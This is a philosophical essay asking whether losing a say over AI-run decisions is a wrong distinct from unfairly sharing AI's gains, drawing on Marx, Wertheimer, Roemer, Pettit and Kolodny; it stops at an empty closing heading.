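# Is disempowerment by AI a distinct moral harm from unfair appropriation of its gains?

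## Two complaints about AI and what would make them different

People object to the way companies are building artificial intelligence (AI) on two main grounds. The first is that a few firms keep most of the gains from AI, while the people whose work, data and purchases help produce those gains get less than a fair share. The second is that AI systems and their owners shape who gets jobs and loans, while the people affected have no part in the decisions. Philosophers usually discuss the first objection as exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone for one's own gain. They have several terms for the second. Disempowerment, the broadest, means losing the ability to affect what happens, whether or not anyone gains power over the person who loses it. Subordination is narrower because it requires a lasting relation in which some people have less power or lower standing than others.

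People often make both objections at once, and it is not obvious whether the objections describe one wrong or two. If having no say in decisions is bad only because it tends to leave people with too little, a government that secured fair payment would solve the whole problem. But if people have a separate claim to a say, fair payment would leave that claim unmet.

### The town

Suppose a company runs an AI system in a town of 100 people, and the system yields a surplus of 1,000 a year. The surplus is what remains after subtracting what was needed to get everyone to take part, which includes the company's costs and ordinary return and whatever it took to get residents to provide their data and become customers. Suppose too that each resident has a moral claim to 8 of the surplus as a fair share. The residents' shares then total 800, which leaves 200 for the company. Theories of fairness disagree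 about how to work out a fair share, but the example fixes the figure so that we can ask about control without settling that dispute first.

The same system also decides who in the town gets loans, jobs and school places. The company chose the criteria and can change them. Residents have no vote on the criteria, no veto, and no procedure for contesting a result and getting it reversed. Any one of these would give them a say, meaning a recognised part in the decision.

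If the company pays each resident 2, it keeps 800, and each resident is 6 short, or 600 across the town. This is the complaint about shares, and it would be the same if the system only sorted parcels. If the company instead pays the full 8 and changes nothing else, nobody is short. But a mother whose daughter did not get a school place can still ask why a company should decide who gets one, by rules that only it can change. The dispute is over whether she has identified a wrong and, if so, whether it is a different wrong from underpayment.

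### Both complaints in public argument

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of church teaching, to "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". He signed the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on labour and capital in the industrial revolution. According to a 2026 essay in The New Republic, the letter deals at length with the dignity of labour and the concentration of power in a handful of companies. These themes do not quite match the two complaints. The dignity of labour involves more than a share of the gains, since a well-paid job can still be degrading.

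The essay itself comes closer. Its author objects both that AI concentrates the surplus in a small number of firms and that these firms are run as "near-absolute monarchies". As evidence of concentration, the author says that 11 of the 15 companies worth a trillion dollars or more are based in the United States, and attributes this partly to low American taxes. This figure counts very large companies of every kind. It gives a rough idea of where wealth has gathered, but it is much weaker evidence about who takes part in decisions, because a company worth a trillion dollars might answer to many people or to one.

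Proposed remedies also fail to separate the two complaints. The New Republic describes a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to move 50 percent of the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund, which would pay every American a dividend, much as Norway shares its oil wealth. A dividend answers the complaint about how the gains are shared. Stock can also carry votes, but whoever managed the fund would control them, and a citizen who received a payment every year might have no more influence on an AI company than before. The essay calls for going further than a dividend and making displaced workers owners. Ownership includes a claim on income, and it may include power over what the company does, as when Engine No. 1, a tiny activist fund backed by large pension funds, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board in 2021. A call for wider ownership doesn't settle whether people have a claim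 to the income, the power, or both.

Researchers who classify the risks of AI have met a similar difficulty. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, partly because people in the field use the same name for different problems and different names for the same problem. Under the heading "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", it describes the unfair distribution as a result of the concentration of power. Loss of human agency and autonomy has a separate heading, in the part of the scheme on how people interact with computers. The town belongs under both headings, because a company holds the power and an AI system makes the decisions. The shared heading does not show that the two complaints are the same, since a catalogue has to put each item somewhere, but it does show that a careful classification need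 not separate having a share of the gains from having a say in decisions.

Slattery and colleagues' description of lost agency includes *feeling* disempowered as well as losing the ability to shape one's life. The feeling does not always match the ability, and disempowerment depends on the ability. The New Republic recounts, at second hand, a software engineer's remarks that he no longer really has to write code. He prompts one AI agent, has another run tests, reviews the result and sends it into production. He seemed proud of the change, but his pride does not show whether he can affect more or less than he used to.

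### Harm and wrong

The question of whether disempowerment is a distinct "moral harm" combines two ideas that philosophers keep apart, harms and wrongs. A harm is a setback to someone's interests, while a wrong is a breach of a claim that someone holds. A baker who loses her customers to a better baker is harmed but not wronged, because she had no claim to those customers.

The reverse case is less familiar. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein (2006), in *Beyond the Harm Principle*, imagines a stranger who lets himself into your home while you are out and naps in your bed. His keys don't damage the lock. He wears a hairnet and special pyjamas to leave no trace, is too light to wear out the mattress, and tidies up before he goes. In a version other writers use, you never find out. The stranger has plainly wronged you, even though he hasn't harmed your interests.

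Ripstein rejects John Stuart Mill's harm principle, the rule that the state may restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others. Mill also wrote that "over his body and mind, the individual is sovereign". Ripstein argues that anyone who takes this sovereignty seriously has to give up the harm principle, because it misses a class of wrongs that most liberals would want the law to forbid. He proposes a "sovereignty principle" instead, which bases the limits of state power on each person's independence. On that view, the stranger wrongs you by using something that was yours to decide about, even though he left the bed as he found it. A man who sneaks into a recovering alcoholic's house and takes the whisky likewise commits theft, even if the owner is better off for it.

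Defenders of the harm principle usually answer by looking for an indirect harm. If strangers napped wherever they liked, people would worry and buy better locks, and the law could forbid the practice for that reason. This may explain a prohibition, but it does not explain the bed owner's grievance against the stranger, which is not about the neighbours' anxiety. People also worry about a great deal of innocent conduct, so a principle that let the state ban whatever worries them would hardly limit the state at all.

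A stronger reply is that people may have an interest in controlling who uses their homes, apart from any consequences of that control. The nap would set back that interest, so we could call it a harm. But doing so adds little, because the harm would consist only in the stranger's disregard for the owner's authority over the bed, which already made the nap a wrong.

There is some reason to keep moral verdicts out of the word "harm". In *Harm*, Michael Rabenberg examines seven requirements that Ben Bradley proposed for any theory of harm and finds five unobjectionable, including the requirement that a theory not presuppose that harming is morally wrong. This requirement is a problem for the complaint about shares as well as the complaint about control. A resident who gets 2 is financially 2 better off than if she had not taken part, because the surplus includes only gains beyond what makes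 taking part worth her while. By that comparison, the company has not harmed her. To find a harm, one has to compare her 2 with the 8 to which she had a claim, which means first deciding that the company wronged her and then inferring the harm from that wrong.

As for control, suppose the system hands out loans, jobs and school places exactly as a fair-minded town meeting would have. No resident then ends up with a worse job, or without a loan they would otherwise have had. The definition of "harm" could then settle the complaint about control before anyone had argued for or against it. The complaint would fail if only losses of that kind counted as harms, and succeed if lack of control counted as a harm by definition. It therefore seems better to read "distinct moral harm" as "distinct wrong". How much people have suffered still affects how serious a wrong is and what compensation they should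 get.

The nap example shows that someone can be wronged without being harmed. It doesn't show that lacking a say in an AI system is one of those wrongs. The person wronged by the nap owns the bed, but the AI system belongs to the company, and the money it lends may be the company's too. Anyone who uses the parallel still has to explain why the residents have a claim to take part in these particular decisions, and much of the disagreement depends on whether they do.

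### Four tests

Four tests help in telling two wrongs from one:

- Each can occur without the other.
- Each is wrong for a different reason.
- Putting one right leaves the other standing.
- They can fall on different people.

Separate occurrence is probably the easiest test to pass, and it proves the least. In the town, it would take one case in which residents receive 8 each but have no say over loans, jobs and places, and another in which they vote on all the criteria but receive only 2. But two wrongs that can occur separately may still be of the same kind. An employer can withhold wages while paying into the pension fund, or pay the wages and neglect the fund, and most people would see both as the same sort of wrong, keeping back money due to the staff.

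For that reason, the test about reasons matters most. The explanation of why 2 each is wrong will refer to the residents' claim on the surplus, though theories of exploitation explain that claim differently. Leaving residents without a say could be wrong for several reasons. If the best explanation is that people without a say end up with less money or worse schools, then the complaint about control depends on a complaint about what people receive, and there is only one basic wrong. If the best explanation is that nobody should have to live under a power they do not control, which is roughly what theories of domination hold, then the two complaints rest on different reasons. The complaint about shares could also depend on the complaint about control, since perhaps an unfair share is wrong because taking it is a use of power over someone. This test is hard to settle because people who agree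 that something is wrong can disagree for a long time about why.

To test by remedy, we raise the payment from 2 to 8 and see what complaint is left. What is left may well have nothing to do with a say. The essay in The New Republic holds that a cheque can replace a wage but not the identity that came with the work. That may be true, but a vote on the system's criteria would not restore a displaced paralegal's identity either. A complaint that remains after full payment passes the test only if a say would cure it. Residents might also freely agree to take 9 each and give up any part in the decisions. They would then have little to complain of, but this would not show that money and a say are the same thing. They would have waived a claim, just as the owner of the bed can invite the stranger in. Most of the wrongs at issue are *pro tanto*, meaning that they count against an arrangement but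 people can waive them and other considerations can outweigh them.

The last test is whether different people can have the two complaints. A retired resident who needs no loan, job or school place loses 6 when the company pays her 2, but the system decides nothing about her. The system does decide whether a man from the next town gets a job he applies for, though he has no claim to a share of the surplus. If the same people always had both complaints, that would be only weak evidence that the complaints are the same, since one person can wrong another in two ways. A landlord, for example, may overcharge a tenant and also read his letters.

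Two wrongs can pass all four tests and still cause each other. A company that sets the terms alone can hold the payment at 2 because nobody can make it pay more, which is the sequence Slattery and colleagues describe. Residents who are 6 short every year have less money for lawyers and campaigns, and less time. The New Republic makes the same point about middle-class American families, who have few hours for civic action after meeting household demands. A burglar who breaks down a door to steal silver gives the householder two complaints, one about the door and one about the silver. Evidence that disempowerment leads to unfair shares, or the reverse, is relevant to preventing them but doesn't settle how many wrongs there are.

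## When an unequal share of AI's gains is exploitation

In the town example, each resident's fair share was 8 by assumption. To show that a company exploits people by paying them only 2, we need an account of what makes a division of gains unfair. For Karl Marx, the unfairness was unpaid labour. For the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, it was a price worse than a competitive market would give, and for the economist John Roemer, it was unequal ownership of productive assets. The differences between these accounts matter most for people who never worked for an AI company, but whose data or writing it used, or whose jobs its systems replaced.

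### Marx and unpaid labour

Marx argued that capitalists exploit workers by keeping part of what the workers produce. Workers own no factories or land, so they must either starve or sell their ability to work, which he called labour power. He thought the price of labour power, like other prices, settles at the cost of producing it, which is the cost of keeping a worker alive and fit for work. But a worker can produce more in a day than she needs to live for a day. Marx called the difference *surplus value*. This is a narrower idea than the surplus in the town, because Marx thought only labour could produce it.

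Vrousalis (2018), in *Exploitation*, describes a worker whose wage is worth 6 hours of labour but whose contract requires her to work 12, so she works the other 6 for nothing. Marx defined the rate of exploitation as S/V, where S is surplus value and V is the value of the labour power the employer buys. Here the rate is 6/6, or 100 percent. If her wage were worth only 4 hours, S would be 8 and the rate would be 200 percent.

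Most economists gave up the theory of value behind this calculation after the 1870s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), it cannot explain why land has value, and one could build an identical theory around corn instead of labour. The theory also wrongly predicts that firms that rely mostly on machines will be the least profitable. Marx wrote the rate of profit as S/(C+V), where C is the value of machines and materials. If S and V are both 100, a firm with a C of 100 earns 50 percent and a firm with a C of 900 earns 10 percent. Economists still dispute whether Marx's later attempt to fix the problem worked. An AI company with expensive chips and few employees is an awkward case for the simple version of the theory, which implies that only those employees can have produced any surplus value there, however much the company earns.

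The philosopher G. A. Cohen tried to defend the charge of exploitation without relying on the labor theory of value. He argued that even if workers don't create value, they create the products that have value, and capitalists take some of the value of those products. But this doesn't explain which transfers are exploitative. A gift is an unequal exchange, yet nobody thinks the recipient exploits the giver. Marxists usually answer that exploitation involves a *forced* transfer. But taxes are compulsory too, and Vrousalis points out that on this definition disabled people who live on benefits would exploit the taxpayers who support them. Exploitation also doesn't seem to require force, since a worker with a decent safety net can still receive an unfair wage.

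### Wertheimer and the competitive price

Wertheimer's account is about prices and doesn't require anyone to work for anyone else. A standard example counts against the simpler view that a fair exchange splits the surplus equally. A hiker lost in the desert pays a stranger $1,000 for a bottle of water. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets about 99.9 percent of the surplus. An equal-split rule would imply that she is exploiting the seller.

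Wertheimer instead compares the $1,000 with the price of water in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side lacks information or faces undue pressure. Perhaps that price is $2. The seller can charge more only because the hiker has nobody else to buy from.

John Locke made a similar distinction in 1661. On his view, a seller may charge more when goods are generally scarce, but not because one buyer is desperate. A merchant could fairly charge more for corn in Dunkirk, where there was nearly a famine, than in Ostend, because the higher price was the going rate in Dunkirk. But if anchors usually sell for 100 pounds, a merchant may not charge 5,000 to the captain of a ship in distress.

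AI makes it easier to find out how much a particular buyer will pay. Suppose a shop would accept $50 for a television and a buyer would pay up to $100. If the shop didn't know her limit, it might charge $75, which would split the $50 surplus equally. If it used an algorithm to estimate her limit, it could charge $99 and leave her with $1 of the surplus. Susser, in *Exploitation in the Platform Age*, argues that personalised pricing can be exploitative when buyers don't know about it and can't easily compare prices. He is less worried when they know and can shop elsewhere, which is roughly what Wertheimer's test would imply.

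Pressure and ignorance do not always make a price unfair. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich than someone who brought one, and the seller hasn't wronged her. It seems to matter how the pressure arose and how severe it is. A competitive price may also be very low because the people selling have few other ways to make a living. Wertheimer accepted that a competitive price might be non-exploitative without being just, all things considered. Roemer thought that a theory of exploitation should deal with this background directly.

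### Roemer and the ownership of capital

Roemer imagines a group leaving society with an equal share, per person, of society's transferable productive assets, such as land and machines. In the simplest version of his test, the group is exploited if its members would be better off after leaving and everyone else would be worse off.

Suppose ten people each earn 2 a year from their labour. One also owns 100 units of AI capital, each yielding 1 a year. The other nine have no capital and do no work for him.

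| | Income of the nine | Income of the owner |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 18 | 102 |
| The nine leave with 90 units of capital | 108 | 12 |
| The nine leave with only what they own | 18 | 102 |

If the nine left with their equal share, they would gain 90 and the owner would lose 90, so the nine count as exploited on the simple test. They are not exploited on Marx's account, because the owner buys no labour power and there is no unpaid labour.

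If the owner paid the nine 90 a year, the exploitation would end. Everyone would then have 12, and nobody would gain or lose if the nine left with their share. The owner would still hold all 100 units of capital and decide how to use them. If he handed over 90 of those units instead, incomes would be the same, but the nine would control most of the capital. Under Roemer's test, the two remedies are equivalent.

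Roemer's full definition, in *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation* (1992), adds a third condition, that the rest of society would be worse off if the group left with only what it already owns. The nine don't meet this condition. The last row of the table shows that the owner gets 102 whether they stay or go, so his wealth doesn't depend on them. They may have a complaint about unjust distribution, but not about exploitation.

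The answer changes if the capital's yield depends on the nine. Suppose each unit yields 1 when they supply data and buy its output, but only 0.4 when they don't. If they left with only what they own, the owner's income would fall from 102 to 42, which satisfies the third condition. The first two would still hold, provided the nine took their data and spending with them. This case is probably closer to reality, since an AI company with no training data and no customers would earn very little.

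The gain can also reach the owner through ordinary trade. In one of Roemer's models, people trade goods but nobody hires anyone, and those with more capital can still meet their needs with less work because those with less capital work longer. In another, poorer people borrow capital instead of selling their labour, and they work exactly as long as they would as employees. By that reasoning, an illustrator who pays to use a company's AI system could be exploited to the same degree as one who works for the company.

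### Why Roemer added domination

In his 1982 book, Roemer had instead added the condition that the rest of society must dominate the group. An example by the social theorist Jon Elster best shows why. Two groups of equal size have equal assets and never trade. One group consists of puritans who work hard only because they can see their lazy neighbours, whom they believe God will punish. The neighbours work little because they blame the puritans' grim way of life on hard work, when its real cause is religion. If the two groups separated, the neighbours would work more and be better off, while the puritans would lose their motivation and be worse off. The simple test therefore implies that the puritans exploit their neighbours, which is very hard to believe.

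The later condition about leaving with one's own assets doesn't exclude this case, because the groups already have equal assets and the neighbours would take the same things with them either way. The domination condition does exclude it, since neither group has power over the other. It also excludes the ten-person example, at least as described, because nothing there gives the owner power over the nine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Exploitation*, Roemer's book presented its conditions as necessary and sufficient, so on that version the owner does not exploit them.

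Roemer admitted that he lacked a clear account of dominance. The philosopher Will Kymlicka objected that the dominance condition was unconnected to the concern about unequal assets that motivated the theory. By contrast, Veneziani (2008) argues in *Exploitation, inequality, and power* that a definition based only on distribution can't distinguish exploitation from other injustices, so it has to include power. Vrousalis goes further and defines exploitation as a form of domination. This would make it harder to treat exploitation and domination as separate moral failures of AI systems, as London and Heidari (2023) do in *Beneficent Intelligence*.

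Elster's example shows that exploitation depends on more than who would gain or lose from a separation, but not that the missing element has to be power. The puritans' gain also seems innocent because they take nothing from their neighbours and use nothing their neighbours made. Requiring instead that the gain come from a group's work, trade or data would exclude the puritans without mentioning domination.

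### Deals that benefit both sides

Vrousalis describes two people who each get 5 from common land. One encloses the land and hires the other, and the owner then gets 100 while the worker gets 6. An equal division would have given them 53 each. The arrangement looks exploitative, but the worker has 1 more than before. If the owner would have done nothing wrong by leaving things as they were, it is hard to see how a change that benefits them both could be morally worse.

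This is an instance of the nonworseness claim. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, dealing with someone cannot be worse than not dealing with them if you had a right not to deal, both of you consent and benefit, and the deal leaves no one else worse off. Most writers on exploitation doubt the claim, though they disagree about what is wrong with it.

We could compare the worker's 6 with a fair deal instead of no deal. She is then 47 short of an equal division. This describes her complaint correctly, but it doesn't explain why an owner who was free to offer nothing had to offer 53.

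Some duties apply only to people who choose to act. Nobody has to run into a burning building to save two children. But if someone does run in and could carry out both at no extra risk, it would be wrong to bring out only one, even though saving one is better than saving none. Similarly, a company may be free not to hire anyone in Nairobi and still have a duty to pay fairly if it does. If this is right, exploiting someone can be wrong even when leaving them alone would have been permissible and worse for them.

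Some owners may also lack the right to refuse a deal. After the enclosure, the worker can't go back to getting 5 from the common land, so an owner's refusal to hire her leaves her much worse off than it would have before. Roemer's account raises this doubt about all large holdings of capital. If the owner of the 100 units has no just claim to 90 of them, he can't defend a bad offer by saying he could have kept those 90 to himself.

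One can also accept the nonworseness claim and conclude that doing nothing is worse than people assume. We tend to blame a trader who sells generators at high prices after a hurricane but not the many people who stayed home, even though only the trader helped. Perhaps we should blame the trader less or the others more.

These replies address whether the deal is wrong, not whether anyone should prevent it. Banning badly paid work may leave workers with no work at all. Wertheimer thought intervention was more promising where one buyer or seller had a monopoly, because a rule against extreme prices might then produce a fairer deal instead of no deal.

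The nonworseness claim applies to only some complaints about AI. It doesn't apply when a company trains a model on a novel without asking the author, because the author didn't consent. It also doesn't apply when an employer replaces its staff with an AI system, because the deal between the employer and the AI company harms the staff, who are not party to it. The claim applies most directly to complaints about badly paid work that people agreed to do for AI companies.

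### Data labellers

Many AI systems depend on people who label training data or remove disturbing content. Susser quotes a 2024 open letter to President Biden in which tech workers in Kenya said many of them earned less than $2 an hour. Some described watching murders, rape and child abuse, often for more than eight hours a day. The letter is the workers' own account, not a survey of pay, but it gives an idea of the conditions behind the complaint.

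Marx's account covers these workers fairly easily. Suppose an hour of labelling adds $6 to what the company can charge, after other costs, and the labeller gets $2. The company keeps the other $4. If we treat these prices as a rough measure of labour value, the rate of exploitation is 200 percent. With Cohen's change, the complaint no longer depends on labour being the source of all value.

Wertheimer's account might not cover these labellers. If many companies compete for labellers and $2 is still the going rate, the low wage resembles the price of corn in Dunkirk, except that jobs are scarce instead of food. If one platform controls most of the work and hides how it sets pay, the wage looks more like the price of the anchor. Susser reports that US regulators have warned about opaque pay algorithms in platform work generally, and about concentrated markets that leave workers few alternatives.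 Whether these concerns apply to a particular group of labellers depends on the market they work in.

On Roemer's account, labellers with very little capital would gain by leaving with an equal share, and the companies would lose. The companies would also lose if the labellers left with only what they own, as long as the companies still needed their labels. But once a company can generate its labels with another AI system, it loses nothing if the labellers leave, so the third condition fails. The labellers then stop being exploited at the moment they lose their income. That result may be correct, because losing a badly paid job is a different misfortune from having one. But it means that a fall in exploitation doesn't always benefit the people who were exploited.

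### Writers, artists and platform users

Writers and artists whose work trained a model usually did that work for themselves or for someone other than the AI company. The company paid them no wage, so Marx's rate of exploitation, the ratio of surplus value to wages (S/V), has no denominator. Some media scholars, such as Christian Fuchs and Mark Andrejevic, extend Marx's framework by treating online activity as labour. Cohen's version comes closer to fitting their case, since writers and artists made products from which the company now gains, but the company didn't force them to make anything.

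Taking without asking may not be exploitation at all. Vrousalis observes that a robber who threatens you for your purse has robbed you, not exploited you. If authors have a right to control the use of their books for training, which is partly a matter of copyright law, using the books without permission looks more like theft. Exploitation better describes the case of an author who accepts a very small licence fee because she expects the company to use her book anyway.

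Wertheimer's test uses the fee an author could get in a competitive market as its benchmark, and that fee may be almost nothing. Suppose a company earns $100 million more from a model trained on a million books than it would without any of them, but would lose only $1 if any single book were removed. If it paid each author what her book adds, it would pay $1 million in total, although the books together add $100 million. No author can bargain for much, because the company can do without her book.

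Benn and Lazar, in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, find a similar gap among platform users, whose clicks and searches companies collect to influence what they see and buy. They compare each user's data to one piece of a priceless jigsaw puzzle in which every piece has many duplicates. A collector who buys a full set cheaply hasn't obviously exploited any of the sellers, since each piece is worth little and assembling the puzzle takes money and skill. Benn and Lazar think free services are a reasonable return for one person's data. But users as a group are essential to the surplus, and companies keep a disproportionate share of it.

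Roemer's test suits this kind of complaint because it applies to groups. If all the authors withdrew their books, the company would lose $100 million, and if all the users left, a platform would have very little to sell. The authors aren't necessarily owed the whole $100 million, since the books wouldn't earn it without the company's model. Authors may have a stronger claim than users. Benn and Lazar argue that a record of someone's clicks is a joint product of the person and the platform, whereas producing something alone could give a person a special claim to control it. They mention intellectual property as a possible example.

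Users may not be the ones who lose money. Susser describes two views of online advertising. On the first, companies use personal data to steer people into spending more, so the money comes from users. On the second, targeted advertising mostly doesn't work, and the money advertisers waste on it pays for services users enjoy for free. If the second view is correct, users benefit at the advertisers' expense. Benn and Lazar are in any case more concerned about the companies' power to decide what to do with everyone's data than about the money.

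### Displaced workers

The claim of exploitation is weakest for workers who have lost their jobs to AI. An employer can't take unpaid labour from someone it no longer employs, and there is no longer a transaction between them whose price Wertheimer could assess. Marxists argue that a "reserve army" of people looking for work holds down wages, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this explains how employers exploit the people who still have jobs.

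Roemer's simple test covers displaced workers who own little, because they would gain by leaving with an equal share of capital and its owners would lose. His full definition probably doesn't cover them, because the owners no longer need their labour. These workers are in much the same position as the nine people who lived alongside the owner of the AI capital and contributed nothing to his income.

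A displaced worker may also belong to another group, though. An illustrator whose drawings helped to train the model that replaced her has contributed to the company's gains, so the arguments about creators apply to her. If she keeps freelancing and pays to use the model, Roemer's comparison between borrowing capital and selling labour is also relevant. A warehouse worker who lost his job to a robot trained in simulation neither helped to train it nor pays to use it. Like the baker who lost her customers, he has been harmed, but he has been wronged only if he had a claim to some of the gains.

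### What sets a fair share

The three accounts give different answers about the town, and none leads directly to 8. On Marx's account, residents who do no work for the company have no unpaid labour to complain about. On Wertheimer's, a fair payment is whatever residents could get for their data and custom if several companies competed for them, which could be more or less than 2.

Under Roemer's formula, the answer depends on who shares the capital. If the 100 residents had equal shares in everything that produces the surplus of 1,000, each would get 10 and the company would keep nothing. If a country of a million people had equal shares, each person would get 0.001. The formula doesn't specify which society to count, so someone has to decide whether it is a town, a country or the world. The same is true of the ten-person example, where the nine could take 90 units only because society had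 ten members.

Someone also has to decide what people may take with them when they leave. In Roemer's account, serfs would be better off leaving with their own land and labour, and workers under capitalism would be better off leaving with an equal share of transferable assets. He also considered dividing the benefits of skill and talent equally. In his 1992 article, he asked whether a fair share of productive assets is equal for everyone or proportional to how much each person works. In the ten-person example, both rules give the same shares if all ten people work the same amount.

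Roemer acknowledged that his verdicts depend heavily on a prior view of property. In one of his examples, Andrea owns a large machine and Bob a small one. Bob could make a living on his own machine, but he chooses to work on Andrea's because he can earn the same living with less effort, and Andrea lives on her profits. Roemer considers Bob exploited, but only because he assumes that the original division of machines was unjust. He had already proposed in *Should Marxists be Interested in Exploitation?* (1985) that exploitation should mean the consequences of an unjust distribution of productive assets.

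An AI company's investors could reply that the distribution isn't unjust, because they risked their money to build something that didn't exist before. Veneziani explains that Roemer traced unequal ownership either to past robbery or to factors such as luck, skill and willingness to save, and thought people didn't deserve to profit so much from those factors. An investor who disagrees with him about luck and skill can accept every figure in the ten-person table and still deny that the nine have a claim to any of the 90.

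## When having no say is subordination

After the company in the town has paid everyone the full 8, the mother whose daughter didn't get a school place may still have a complaint. On Philip Pettit's account, her complaint is that she lives under a power she doesn't control, while on Niko Kolodny's, it is that the arrangement sets her below other people. Both descriptions are often true, but the two philosophers disagree about some versions of the town and about what would remedy her complaint.

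### Pettit and the kindly master

Pettit takes his idea of freedom from the Roman republic, where being free meant not being a slave. As he put it in an interview with the magazine Persuasion, a free person had no "boss". The slave of a gentle master might spend his days much as he pleased, but the Romans still considered him unfree, because he depended on the master's continued goodwill.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, builds up to this idea from single choices. An agent interferes with a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it (usually by attaching a penalty), misleading her about it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. The agent *dominates* her in that choice if it can interfere more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. In Pettit's example, a worker can say what she likes at election time only because her employer, who could fire her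 for her political opinions, is willing to let her.

Small powers of this sort are common. Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements don't follow him across his devices and spoil the surprise. He has changed what he does even though nobody has interfered with him. Hamilton treats this as a real constraint, but it doesn't seem to be a serious loss of freedom. Pettit objects firmly only to power over the *basic liberties*, the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as speaking, moving house, making contracts and getting access to resources. People have enough protection in these choices when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

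The company's system may not meet this definition. A lender who refuses a loan leaves the applicant with the options she already had, so the refusal may not count as interference. The better case for domination is that one company controls loans, jobs and school places together and can change the criteria whenever it likes. If it added a criterion that counted against its critics, a resident who spoke out could lose her chance of a mortgage. The company has the same kind of power over a whole town that the employer has over the worker, even if it would never use it. Pettit makes a similar point about a team of lifeguards, who would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

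Kolodny objects that domination, understood this way, is inescapable. Your neighbours could always band together against you, so they would seem to dominate you already. Pettit replies by distinguishing an agent who can interfere with you from the mere possibility of such an agent forming. Neighbours who have never thought of combining, and don't know that they could, aren't yet an agent with any power. This seems right about most neighbours, although it oddly implies that they could start to dominate you just by realising that they could combine. Pettit's distinction also separates a company that already controls a town's loans from a start-up that might do so in ten years. Residents have reason to worry about the start-up only in proportion to how likely it is to gain that control.

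### Kolodny and the claim against inferiority

Kolodny (2024), in *The Pecking Order*, a short summary of his 2023 book of the same name, argues that people have a political objection to being beneath someone else in a social hierarchy, beyond their objections to unfair distribution and violations of rights.

Kolodny argues by elimination. People have *claims to improvement*, which are claims that others make their lives better when doing so isn't too great a burden. They also have *claims against invasion*, such as the claim that others not use their bodies without permission. Suppose a state satisfied every claim to improvement. Wilson (2024) explains in *The Pecking Order*, a review of Kolodny's book, that on Kolodny's view such a state could also use force only in ways that people's rights allow, mostly as justified defence. Most of us would still think that its power over us needed some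 special justification. Kolodny (2022), in *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy*, calls this remaining concern a "stubborn residue". He thinks the best explanation for it is that the state consists of people who have vast, final and inescapable power over everyone else.

The payment of 8 satisfies a claim to improvement, or at least one of the same general type. If Kolodny is right, it couldn't satisfy a claim against inferiority, just as a good wage couldn't make up for a caste system.

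On Kolodny's account, one person can stand below another in several ways. She may be under the other's power, have less power than the other over third parties, or receive less regard (respect, courtesy and willingness to help) for no good reason. *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny 2025) illustrates the second with hitchhikers. Nobody interferes with a hitchhiker by driving past. But if drivers often pick up white hitchhikers and never pick up black ones, white hitchhikers can get other people to do things for them that black hitchhikers can't. This is a hierarchy even if no driver dominates anybody.

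Most inequalities of power are harmless, and Kolodny explains this with what he calls *tempering factors*. An inequality may matter less, or not at all, if it is brief, covers only a few matters, is easy to escape, or exists between people who are equals in some more important relationship. For example, a referee has power over a striker for only ninety minutes, and nobody thinks this makes the striker socially inferior.

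However, Sharp (2023) points out in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* that Kolodny traces claims to improvement to familiar interests, such as living a flourishing life, but names no comparable interest behind claims against inferiority. Sharp also wonders why being under someone's power and receiving less regard should belong to a single kind of complaint. Kolodny's main argument is that without claims against inferiority we would have to give up many ordinary political convictions, such as those about corruption and discrimination. That would be a considerable loss, but someone could accept it. If hierarchy were bad only because it leads to poverty, fear and low self-worth, the mother's complaint would probably fail the test about reasons.

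### Two verdicts on the same town

The accounts differ if the residents know nothing about the system and believe, for example, that a committee of teachers allocates school places. On Pettit's account the company still dominates them, and they would be right to say so if they found out years later. Pettit reads Kolodny as saying that subordination exists only when the parties register the difference in power, because the stronger uses or welcomes it or the weaker submits to it. If that reading is correct, a company could avoid subordinating people by hiding its system from them. That is an awkward result, since so many automated decisions go unnoticed.

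Pettit also argues that goodwill could end subordination but not domination. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. Pettit says that if Torvald regretted this power and never used it, Kolodny would have no complaint left, whereas Pettit would still want to change the law. But this doesn't seem to follow, because Kolodny lists gratitude for unused power among the signs of submission. If Nora were grateful for her husband's restraint, she would still be his subordinate. A resident who thanked the company for being reasonable about her mortgage might be subordinate in the same way.

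Pettit and Kolodny also disagree about who can commit this wrong. Pettit thinks a company can dominate people as a person can. Kolodny thinks it makes no sense to rank a human being below a company, so he would look for the directors or engineers behind it. Neither account easily covers someone who loses control to a market or the spread of habits without anyone gaining power over her.

The hierarchy might also remain after the company loses its discretion. Suppose a law fixes the criteria so that nobody can change them at will, but they favour families from the north side of town for no good reason. Families from the south side are no longer at the company's mercy, but they still rank lower. Kolodny's account covers their complaint directly. He has called the concern with domination an "unstable amalgam" of two worries, about invasion and about hierarchy.

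Pettit would give residents legal protection, including ways to challenge the company, that doesn't depend on anyone's good character. Kolodny sets more conditions. Those in power should have impersonal reasons for their position and no more discretion than those reasons justify. Their decisions should apply to them too, they should answer to the people below them, and everyone should have an equal opportunity to influence them. But he leaves open whether equal influence is necessary if the other conditions hold. The claim against subordination therefore differs slightly from a claim to a vote, and might be met by published criteria that bind the directors' own children, together with an appeal that can reverse a decision.

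A vote might not be enough on its own, either. In Kolodny's formal sense, two people have equal influence if their votes would have the same chance of deciding the result, assuming every pattern of other votes is equally likely. Ten south-side voters in a town of 100 have equal influence in this sense even if the other 90 outvote them every year. Kolodny acknowledges that the assumption is unrealistic.

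### Lazar's three questions

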